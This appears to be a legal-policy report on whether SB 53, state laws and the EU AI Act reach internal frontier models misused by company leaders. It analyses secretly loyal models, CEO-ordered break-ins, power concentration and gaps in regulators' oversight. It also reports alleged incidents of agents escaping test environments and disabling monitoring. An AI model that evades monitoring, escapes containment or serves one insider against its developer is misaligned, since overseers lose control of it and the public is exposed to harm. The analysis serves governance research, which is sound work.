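The hidden-loyalty case looks more like embezzlement than like Refco's fraud. Refco's insiders propped up the company, while a developer gains nothing from a model that would side with the chief executive against the company. The nearest precedent is *CBI Holding* (2008), in which a federal appeals court upheld a finding that a chief executive had abandoned his company's interests when he committed fraud to get a bigger bonus and keep personal control of the company. But Read doubted that the case established a broad rule and refused to let the exception depend on the insiders' intent. An executive could also claim that models loyal to him would protect the company from spies or a hostile takeover. If a court accepted that the scheme even partly benefited the company,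 the exception would probably not apply.

However, a court need not apply the exception if these doctrines don't answer the question at issue under SB 53. DeMott (2003) explains in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* that attributing an agent's knowledge to a principal determines the principal's rights and duties towards third parties with whom the agent deals. An executive who secretly retrains a model is not dealing with an outsider on the company's behalf. According to the Harvard comment, the US Supreme Court generally reads agency law into a statute only when doing so furthers the legislature's purpose.

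Read defends attribution partly because it gives companies a reason to choose honest officers and supervise them. But if an executive's secret loyalty automatically counted as the company's will, a developer would have less reason under SB 53 to guard against such loyalties. Pennsylvania's highest court had a related concern in 2010, in a case about a hospital operator whose officers had allegedly concealed its losses from the board. The court thought it "ill-advised, if not perverse" to charge the organisation with the officers' knowledge for the benefit of an outsider who had colluded with them.

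Agency law also treats an agent and his principal as separate whenever they are in conflict. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and must not use the principal's property for his own purposes. These duties would be meaningless if the law always treated the agent's will as the principal's. When an executive deceives his board, the better reading is therefore that the model evades the developer's control.

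The reporting duty would still be weak while only he knew. If his knowledge counts as the company's, the model has not deceived the company and there is no incident to report. If it doesn't, there may be an incident, but the company hasn't discovered it, so the 15 days haven't started. The state could argue that his knowledge should count as the company's for the deadline but not for the deception, because a company should answer to the public for its officers even when they have deceived it. A court might find that distinction too convenient.

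### Rogue executives, willing boards and founders

SB 53 could most plausibly cover the executive who acts without the board's knowledge. The harm threshold would still apply, and making a model secretly loyal to the executive injures nobody by itself. But the developer's safety framework must address foreseeable and material risks before any harm occurs. Forethought has publicly warned of this risk, so a developer would struggle to call it unforeseeable. The state would still have to connect the risk to a single incident that could cause harm on the required scale.

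The result may be the opposite if the board approves the loyalty with full knowledge. The model then does what the company has decided, so it neither evades nor deceives the developer. This part of the act would therefore be harder to apply to a conspiracy that includes the whole board than to one executive acting alone. If the company's published framework prohibited such training, the state might do better to argue that the company broke the framework or lied about following it.

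Agreement based on incomplete information is different, because the American Law Institute's rule on consent requires the agent to act in good faith and disclose the material facts he knows. Directors who approved "better instruction-following for senior staff" have not consented to a model that would help the chief executive against them. The rule was written for ordinary breaches of duty, but a court could sensibly use it to decide whether the developer had really accepted the model's loyalty to the chief executive.

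A founder with voting control can usually elect and replace the directors, but his votes don't turn his private orders into company decisions. If he hides the model's loyalty to him from an independent board, SB 53 could cover the model's conduct, just as it could if a hired executive did the same. However, he could replace directors who object with people who will approve the loyalty. Harm the model caused before the approval might still count as harm from evading the company's control, but later harm probably would not. If he is the only director and officer, it is hard to identify any company control, separate from his own, that the model could be evading, though the published framework would still bind the company.

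New York and Illinois copied the relevant part of California's definition, so the same question arises there. A developer would have a somewhat better argument in New York, where courts would start from *Kirschner* and the statute does not instruct them to construe it liberally. But *Kirschner* was about when a company could sue its advisers, not what a safety statute means by control.

### Authorizing one's own changes

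SB 53's clause on protecting unreleased weights from insiders depends on whether a modification was "unauthorized", so it doesn't raise the question of evasion. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority only if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants him to act as he does. A chief executive's permission to approve training runs hardly supports a belief that the company wants a model that will act against its interests. If he hid the change, he probably knew that his permission didn't cover it.

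California law is more generous to him in one respect, because an agent can also have actual authority when the principal carelessly lets the agent believe he has it. The Supreme Court of California quoted this rule in a dispute over a letter agreement that a company found in a former employee's desk. A board that never asked who could alter the weights may have carelessly let him believe he had the authority to do so.

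Section 2306 of the California Civil Code limits that risk by denying an agent authority for any act that defrauds the principal if the person the agent deals with knows or suspects the fraud. An engineer's suspicion could therefore defeat the executive's claim that he authorized the change. But if only AI workers carried out the retraining, as in Forethought's scenario, there might be no "person" whose suspicion counted.

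A company could also argue that "unauthorized" has a narrower, technical meaning because the clause concerns "cybersecurity practices". If a court read the word as the Supreme Court read federal computer-crime law in *Van Buren*, an executive with formal permission to change the weights would be authorized to change them for any reason. If the company had a written rule requiring a second person's approval, there would be little doubt that a change made without it was unauthorized. Forethought recommends security that is "robust against senior executives", but SB 53 does not require this.

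## Whether EU duties apply before a model reaches the market

California's SB 53 binds a developer from the start of training and explicitly mentions internal use. The EU AI Act has no comparable clause and treats AI largely as a product. A developer can therefore argue that the Act does not yet apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use, although the same argument would fail under SB 53. The argument is weak if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU, because some duties then begin during training. It is much stronger if the company's leaders never plan to release the model and keep it from their European staff.

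### When the Act applies

Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network itself. A system is a model combined with whatever lets it act, such as an interface, software tools and access to other computers. The Act applies to a provider, broadly a company that develops AI under its own name, if the company does any of the following:

- places an AI system on the Union market
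- puts an AI system into service in the Union
- places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market

It also applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority (a "deployer"), and to providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output is for use in the EU.

A company places a system or model on the market when it first supplies it on the EU market for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The phrase "own use" is the closest the Act comes to mentioning internal use, and it applies only to systems, not models.

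*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, sets out four ways Article 2(1) could cover internal use.

| Route | Internal use that might fit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Own use: the developer puts a system into service for itself | Staff in the EU receive an internal AI assistant | Covers systems, not models, and only use in the Union |
| Market supply: the developer places a system on the market by supplying its own business | Staff in the EU use the same assistant for the company's business | Stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" |
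| Local users: the people using the system are in the EU | An engineer in Dublin uses a coding agent built in California | Brings few duties for most systems |
| Output: people in the EU use the system's results | A system in California does research for colleagues in Dublin | Brings few duties for most systems |

The own-use route is the most convincing, because the words "own use" would have little purpose if a company could give its staff a new system without putting it into service. The company would put the system into service when its engineers first used it for coding or research. If leaders later used it to hack rivals, they might argue that this was not use "for its intended purpose", because the Act defines that purpose by the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documents, none of which would mention such a plan. But later misuse would not remove a system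 already in service from the Act's scope.

The market-supply route is much weaker. It depends on reading "commercial activity" to include a company's use of its own product, as the EU's deforestation regulation does. Pistillo accepts that this reading would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The Commission's Blue Guide to EU product law also counts against it, since it says that a company that makes a product for its own use generally does not place it on the market.

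The local-users and output routes cover a lot of internal use but impose few duties. The systemic-risk duties bind only providers of general-purpose models, and someone who uses an ordinary coding agent has very few duties under the Act. These routes matter mainly for the rules on elections and manipulation, which apply to AI systems.

### How a model could come into scope through a system

Article 55 contains the duties to manage systemic risk. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers who put AI systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Stix and colleagues read it as also covering providers who put models into service, which would bring internal models directly into scope. Pistillo, who co-wrote that earlier report, treats the difference in wording as a serious objection in the later memorandum. A developer that uses a model in house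 and never markets it seems to stay outside Article 55.

In the memorandum, Pistillo answers that a model can do very little on its own. To write and run code, it needs tools, computing power and access to the company's files, and a developer that supplies these has built the model into a system. Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and used to improve the company's data centres and the training of Gemini itself. Once staff in the EU use such a system, the company has put it into service for its own use. According to Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Act, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its provider integrates it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service.

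The factual part of this argument holds for all three running cases, because a model cannot break into a network, trade shares or train its successor without tools. The argument is legally weaker because it relies on a recital. Pistillo cites the Court of Justice's *Casa Fleischhandels* judgment (1989) for the principle that a recital can help interpret a rule, but the court held in the same passage that a recital cannot itself be a rule. A developer would argue that Article 3 defines market placement, that a tool for its own staff is not on any market, and that Recital 97 cannot change the definition. The Commission could reply that the definition covers supply for "use" as well as for distribution, so the recital only explains what the wording already allows. That is a reasonable reply, but no court appears to have tested it.

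Pistillo also points out that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable models, which are the most likely to do serious harm. This argument is stronger as policy than as law, because the legislators deliberately gave model providers lighter duties than the makers of high-risk systems and may have accepted some gaps as a result.

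Recital 97 also exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Accordingly, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models treats a company as placing a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. An unreleased model that does much of the work of training the company's next product could well meet the first condition, and one that copies personal files from an agency in Paris would meet the second.

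The exception does not help the largest developers anyway. Under Recital 97, general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the damage they could do. This sentence comes directly after the exception for internal processes, so the more natural reading is that internal use does not exempt a model with systemic risk. A developer could still argue that "always" settles which models the duties cover but not when the duties start. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, so practically any model in the three cases would qualify.

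The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that relies on a narrower reading of "placing on the market" should expect a dispute. The Commission doesn't appear to have issued a statement in 2026 that settles how the Act applies to purely internal models, and Pistillo still calls the question open in a revised text from that year.

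### The research exceptions

Apollo's memorandum originally examined three objections to coverage. One was that companies put systems, not models, into service. The others were based on two exceptions for research.

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company has developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to a pilot plant or full production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study how deception arises would be scientific. A system that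 makes better use of the company's chips for the next training run would be product-oriented, and the Act would cover it.

The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still does pure science, and the EU's data protection law counts privately funded technological development as scientific research. A developer could therefore argue for a broad exception that covers much of its internal AI work. But hacking, trading and political persuasion fall outside the exception, however broadly it is read. The leaders' best argument would be that the company built and introduced the system only for research, and that their own use was unauthorized. That might work for a specialised scientific model, but hardly for a general-purpose model that staff also use to write code and draft contracts.

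The other exception, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as consistent with the Act covering internal use, because the exclusion ends once the company starts using the result. It is less clear which activities the exclusion covers before then. An early version of Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, put all training outside the Act, including the later stages in which a developer adjusts a model's behaviour. The current version does not settle whether all training is excluded.

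The change matters for the hidden-loyalty case because secretly retraining a model is a form of development. If Article 2(8) exempts all training before first use, the retraining itself might not breach the Act, though later use of the altered model could. The exemption expressly does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so in the break-in case the chief executive could not rely on it by calling the attack on his rivals a test of the model's abilities.

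The definition of a general-purpose AI model similarly excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could therefore argue that its internal research assistant is not yet a general-purpose AI model. But Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities, so it would not cover a model that also trades shares.

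### A model never used in the Union

All of the routes in Pistillo's memorandum require some connection with the EU, which is easy to find for a model in wide internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, and if engineers there use an internal assistant, that probably satisfies the own-use and local-users routes. However, Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear, so a developer might argue that an assistant running on American servers is in use in America, even if the user is in Ireland.

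Leaders who wanted secrecy would not give the model to the Dublin office. If only the chief executive and five colleagues in San Francisco can use it, the company has not put it into service in the Union, and nobody there deploys it. EU duties could then apply only through the output route, which depends on whether the output is used in the Union. If the model breaks into servers in Frankfurt, its commands run in the EU, so one can fairly argue that its output is used there. Messages it writes for French voters are a clearer case. But the output route covers only systems. The model would still not be on the Union market, so the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk would probably not apply.

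EU law is therefore weakest when the fewest people have access to the model. The Act probably covers a model that a company shares with thousands of staff across the world, but probably not one that six people keep to themselves in one American building, which is the situation Stix and colleagues and Forethought fear most. A company can also fall outside both the American and the European rules. For example, Safe Superintelligence may earn too little for California to require a framework from it, and it might have no duties under EU law if it has no sales or users there.

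EU duties are more likely to cover an unreleased model if the developer already sells another version of it in the EU. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and includes the provider's later development of that model, before or after release. A helpful-only version, or a version that an executive has secretly retrained, often comes from the same run as the released product. The Commission could then treat it as part of a model that is on the Union market and subject to every duty, even if the altered copy never leaves California. No authority seems to have applied the guidelines this way, but the reading follows fairly directly from them. It would not cover a model that the developer's leaders built with a new pre-training run and never released.

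### What binds a developer before release

If a provider plans to place a model on the Union market, several duties begin before it does so. The table lists them in rough order, drawing on the Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can comply with the Act.

| Duty | When it starts | Does it depend on a planned release? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission (Article 52) | Within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 operations, or of the developer learning that it will | Probably |
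| Assess and mitigate systemic risk (Article 55) | Covers risks from development, though the exact start is disputed | Probably |
| Adopt a safety framework (Code) | Within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before market placement | Yes, if the duty to notify does |
| Run lighter evaluations (Code) | At set points throughout the model's life | Not on the Code's wording |
| Complete a full risk assessment and a Model Report (Code) | Before market placement | Yes |

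The duty to notify can arise before training starts, because a developer has to reserve computing power in advance and so knows roughly how much it will use. If a company commits on January 1 to a training run that will pass the threshold, it must notify the Commission by January 15. If it notifies on that day and follows the Code, its framework must be ready by February 12, when the model may be only partly trained.

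Whether this applies to a model that the developer never intends to sell is less certain. The European Commission's FAQ states in one place that providers must notify the Commission "when developing a model with systemic risk", without mentioning release. Elsewhere, it refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". The process for contesting a model's classification also supports early duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, which could be well before release.

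On the other side, the Act defines the provider of a model as someone who develops it and places it on the market. On this wording, a company that develops a model but never places it on the market is not its provider. The two positions can be reconciled if the early duties are preparation for a sale. On that reading, a developer training a model for the Union market must notify, while one training a model only for itself in California need not. But this makes the duty depend on the company's intentions, which its leaders decide and can misstate. They could also change their minds after training ends, and notify only then.

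Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, but Article 2(8) excludes development before release. Article 2(8) is better read as leaving the research itself unregulated, while Article 55 still requires a company that places a model on the market to have dealt with the risks that arose during its development. Recital 114 supports this reading, since it calls for model evaluations, in particular before a model's first placement on the market. The alternative is to read "development" in Article 55 as meaning only further work on a model that is already on the market.

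The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) spells out duties before release in more detail than the Act does. A signatory's framework must take account of the models it is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". Signatories assess systemic risk continuously throughout the model's life, with lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose. These points may depend on the computing power used in training, the stage of development, who has access or what the model can operate. A developer could therefore set a trigger for the day it gives an internal team access to a new model, or the day it lets the model run code without approval. Under a later measure that Pistillo quotes, signatories go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

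These are the most useful European rules on internal use, but their legal basis is weak. The Code is voluntary. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Samwald and colleagues describe the Code as a guide to demonstrating compliance with the Act, so it cannot extend the Act to a model outside the Act's scope. A signatory that ignored the Code for a model it never sold could argue that it had no duty under the Act for that model.

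The last and most detailed disclosure is the Model Report, in which a provider describes a model's risks and safeguards. The report must also describe how the company has already used the model, including to develop and oversee other models. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before placing the model on the market. For most models, the wait for this report may be short. METR estimated in May 2026 that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average, according to Pistillo. But if a company's leaders never release the model, the report never falls due, and the AI Office would have to learn of the model in some other way.

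Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the slow-accumulation case, the $4 billion from the model would raise the maximum fine in the following year by as much as $120 million. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's sale, or order its withdrawal from the market. Leaders who had no plans to sell the model would worry only about being required to reduce the risk.

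### Harm done by the provider itself

A risk falls under Article 55 only if it is systemic. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", the series of businesses and users between a developer and the public.

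A developer could argue from this definition that the Act is about harm that spreads through products. A flaw in a released model reaches thousands of companies that build on it, whereas a model used by six people has no value chain. This is the best textual argument that Article 55 doesn't cover abuse by a company's own leaders. It is reasonably strong for a single break-in carried out with an isolated model, but weak for a model with a hidden loyalty. If that model helps to train the next commercial version and passes on its loyalty, as in Forethought's scenario, the harm reaches every customer through the value chain, as the definition describes.

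There are also good reasons to think the duties cover the provider's own conduct. Article 55 refers to the "use" of a model without specifying whose use, and Pistillo notes that the Code's glossary defines the term as use "by the Signatory or other actors". Recital 110 mentions intentional misuse and harm to democratic processes and economic security. The Act does not exempt misuse by the provider or its officers.

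The European definition also has no equivalent of SB 53's harm thresholds, single-incident test, list of crimes or condition about human oversight. How closely the chief executive supervises a break-in therefore makes no difference. A slow gain in economic or political power can meet the definition if its effect on the Union is large enough. EU law covers a considerably broader range of risks than California's, and its main limits are on when and where it applies.

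The Code's first appendix sorts risks into five types, from public health to society as a whole, and mentions concentration of power among its examples. It doesn't specify whose power, but a developer's leaders are an obvious possibility. Being mentioned there doesn't make the risk systemic. Under the Code, each signatory commits to list the risks that could stem from its model, examine the nature and sources of each, and decide which are systemic. The company has to write scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and judge whether it is acceptable only if it decides that concentration of power is systemic for its model.

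The Code leaves signatories no such choice about four risks, which every one of them must assess in full:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which includes using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers

Cyberattacks and manipulation cover much of what leaders might do to gain power, so a company that called concentration of power too speculative to assess would still have to consider what its model could do to a rival's network or to a parliament. But it could consider only misuse by outside criminals. The Code requires companies to interpret the appendix in good faith when its meaning is in doubt, but doesn't expressly require them to consider misuse by their own chief executive. According to BCLP, senior management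 is also responsible for oversight where appropriate, so executives may be judging a risk that they themselves pose.

### Systems that influence votes or manipulate people

The Act's rules on AI systems expressly apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use, so they don't raise the same difficulty as the rules on models. Two of the rules on systems are relevant to political persuasion.

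Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics. A system that writes personal messages to voters or talks with them online is therefore high-risk, but one that only advises the leaders on where to advertise probably is not. The company cannot easily avoid the duties of a provider of a high-risk system by saying it built the system for research, because Article 25 places those duties on anyone who turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use.

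Those duties require the provider to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, keep logs, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. They do not apply until December 2, 2027, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the rules for Annex III systems. A system that a company puts into service before that date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives leaders who start early an advantage.

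Point 8(b) also concerns only votes. Persuading ministers, regulators, journalists or the public about a policy between elections is not on the list, though a company that wants lighter regulation or a government contract might find it more useful than swinging an election.

Article 5 already applies and carries the Act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It bans putting into service or using a system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers a developer's own use as clearly as a customer's. Because the Act also covers systems whose output is used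 in the EU, the ban can apply to a system in California that targets people there.

Very effective persuasion does not by itself breach the ban, nor does lobbying with honest arguments. Even a deceptive political campaign may fall outside it, because the ban requires significant harm. Recital 29 describes such harm mainly as damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests, and a changed vote is not harm of either kind. The ban might therefore fit the trading half of the slow-accumulation case better than the political half. If the model deceived European investors into ruinous trades, their losses would be the kind of financial harm the recital describes.

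### The three cases under EU law

In the break-in case, whether the EU duties apply depends mostly on who else had the model. Suppose the company's engineers in Dublin use it every day inside an internal assistant. If the Commission's likely reading of Recital 97 is right, the model counts as placed on the market, and the company had to assess and mitigate the risk of large-scale cyberattacks before its chief executive gave the order. The company would breach Article 55 by lacking an adequate safeguard, such as monitoring that the chief executive could not switch off, rather than by carrying out the attack. It would matter little if all the victims were American, because the duty concerns what the model could do in the EU. If the model had never left headquarters and came from a new training run, Article 55 would probably not apply, and the Commission would have little to rely on even if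 some victims were European.

The argument for applying EU duties to the hidden-loyalty case is stronger if the executive altered a version of a model on sale in the EU. On the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle, the altered copy is still part of that model. Under the Code, signatories should guard against insider threats, and Samwald and colleagues suggest reviewing training data for signs of tampering. Both measures would be directly relevant to an executive who slipped his own examples into the training data. As in California, it is hard to say whether his scheme also counts as a loss of human control, since one human still has control. The company would not need to settle that point if it had already identified concentration of power as a systemic risk.

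EU law covers only parts of a slow accumulation of power. It largely does not apply to trading profits made in New York. If the model is in service in the EU, the company should have assessed the risk of harmful manipulation, and SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. From December 2027, using the model for messages to European voters will also trigger the duties for high-risk systems. But the company's leaders can avoid most of these duties by keeping the model in America, relying on honest arguments and addressing officials instead of voters. The AI Act will then probably not restrain them, even if they gain considerable influence over European policy.

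## Whether regulators and auditors would find out

California's officials learn about an unreleased model mainly from the company that built it. Under SB 53, a large developer sends Cal OES a summary of its own assessment of the risks from using its models internally. This can work when the danger is a rogue model or a careless engineer, because the company's leaders want to catch these problems too. It is less likely to work when the danger is the chief executive, because the people who write the summary work for him. Outside auditors could help, but the company usually hires them, and the fine for hiding the truth is tiny compared with what the leaders might gain.

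### Summaries for Cal OES

SB 53 requires a large developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summary is due every three months unless the developer chooses "another reasonable schedule" and notifies the office in writing. The law doesn't define "reasonable" or require the office to approve the schedule.

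Because the duty is to summarise "any" assessments, it covers only those that exist, and a company that made none in a given quarter would have nothing to send. It couldn't skip assessments altogether, since its framework must describe how it assesses these risks and it must follow that framework. But it decides how often to make them and what to examine. If it studies whether its models might escape but never whether its chief executive might misuse them, its summary can be complete and truthful without mentioning the risk of misuse by the chief executive.

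Even a thorough summary would leave out a lot. The slow-accumulation case mostly falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, so the summary needn't mention the months of trading and persuasion. In the hidden-loyalty case, the staff who write the summary don't know what the executive has done. In the break-in case, officials might learn that someone inside the company could launch hundreds of hacking agents, but not that anyone had done so.

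The public can't see the summaries, which are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for internal models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that requirement among the September 2025 changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is fair, since an account of what an unreleased model can do to computer networks would interest attackers, but confidentiality also prevents journalists, rivals and independent researchers from spotting an implausible summary.

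Confidentiality may even keep the summaries from the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for a penalty under the act. The text in AGORA expressly allows Cal OES to pass incident reports and employees' reports to other state agencies, but that list doesn't include summaries of internal use. Cal OES could argue that the Attorney General's lawyers have a "specific need to know", which seems reasonable, but a developer could reply that the phrase refers to Cal OES's own staff. The annual public report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027 covers incidents but not the summaries.

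Much of the system is still unsettled. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, noted that Cal OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering contact details on its website in the meantime. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still treated basic choices as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive.

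The idea behind SB 53, as the Carnegie report's title describes it, is that the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. So far, California relies more on trust than on verification. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to inspect a model, demand the assessment behind a summary or question the people who wrote it. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California will need to strengthen its means of evaluating models, and call the act a first step.

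### Gaps in what regulators can see

Kwon and Casper had reached a more critical conclusion in January 2026. They compared how the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act treat an AI system that its developer never releases. Because they relied on the wording of these texts rather than companies' filings, they could assess what the rules would let regulators see but not what regulators have seen. The study predates New York's amendment of March 2026, Illinois's law and California's laws on auditors.

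They found that the rules leave it unclear which internal uses count. For example, SB 53 does not define "extensively". They also found that the rules provide for assessments at fixed points, although internal systems change continuously, and that regulators lack the information to know where to look.

Kwon and Casper illustrate the timing problem with a system that its developer assesses in January. Staff retrain it daily throughout February and connect it to new tools. By March it may be able to do much more, but if the company's own criteria treat each small change as immaterial, officials may hear nothing until the next quarterly summary. An executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would know the schedule and could order the retraining a week after an assessment. Staff can also turn one assessed model into several versions for different purposes, and the loyal version might be one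 that nobody has assessed.

Regulators face a partly circular problem. They normally establish that the law covers a company before demanding its documents, but for an internal model, those documents contain the facts that establish coverage, such as the computing power used in training. California has no register of covered developers, so Cal OES has to work out which companies owe it a summary. That is easy for OpenAI but harder for a company that sells nothing. In Europe, the Code of Practice requires reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life, even before release. If a model stays in house, regulators otherwise mostly receive a high-level framework.

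The study covers internal use in general, but its argument applies more strongly to a company's leaders. An engineer who misuses a model has to hide it from managers, who may report it if they find out, while a chief executive can decide what the company assesses and who signs the summary.

Kwon and Casper describe possible remedies without recommending any. One is to start a company's duties once a model has used a certain amount of computing power in operation, which is harder to disguise than the purpose of the work. This threshold might well catch the slow-accumulation case, since many copies of a model trading for months would use a lot of computing power. Officials would learn that something large was running, but not that the leaders were using it to influence politics. Another remedy is a continuous, inspectable record of changes to each system, which would be more useful against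 a hidden loyalty.

### The July attack as a test

The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of how these arrangements work in practice. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over it. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks the company had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping the test environment.

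The state investigated with subpoenas, a stronger tool than any Cal OES has under SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, though it did tell the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. A company spokesman told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the state (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

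Many of those 80 incidents may not have required a report, because SB 53 sets a high bar for reportable incidents (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

Nobody accuses OpenAI's leaders of ordering the attack, so the case is only indirect evidence about misuse by a company's leaders. It does suggest that the victims of a break-in would probably be the first to notice, because they could see that someone had copied their files. Investigators would need the company's logs to learn who gave the order, and the chief executive would have a say in how the company answered the subpoena. The logs may also be incomplete. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that it had found internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do that unprompted, a person with full access could presumably have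 them do it on request.

### Registers, auditors and embedded evaluators

Developers must renew their filings in New York's register every two years, as Kwon and Casper explain, so officials should have a fairly current list of the companies covered and their main owners, but not of the models those companies keep in house.

Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The audits are annual and start in 2028. They must cover internal controls, so a good auditor could ask whether one person can change unreleased weights or erase a log. The developer presumably chooses and pays the auditor, since it is responsible for getting the audit. An audit of controls might expose the weakness that allowed a hidden loyalty into a model, but it would probably not find the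 loyalty itself unless the auditor could also examine the training data.

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register with the Government Operations Agency from January 2029. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations" with state credentials. A later executive order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Although audits are optional, having one may reduce a developer's liability if its AI does harm.

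The independence rules are fairly strict. An auditor can't review its own earlier work, or assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the company within the past 12 months. It can't take on an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. That could include wanting to be hired again next year, but hardly any paid auditor would qualify under that reading. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July attack, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The pool of specialists is also small. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined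 OpenAI.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Someone who works alongside the staff every day has a better chance than an auditor who visits once a year of noticing that six people are using a model nobody else has seen. But without a law requiring the arrangement, the company can choose the evaluators, limit what they see and end their access. They would be a check on the chief executive only if they could read the logs of his own model use and report to the board or the state without his consent.

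In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, Newsom asked state agencies how the law could require external evaluators. The opening recitals refer to familiar dangers from outsiders and from the models themselves, citing individuals who apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI and agents that defeated security protocols.

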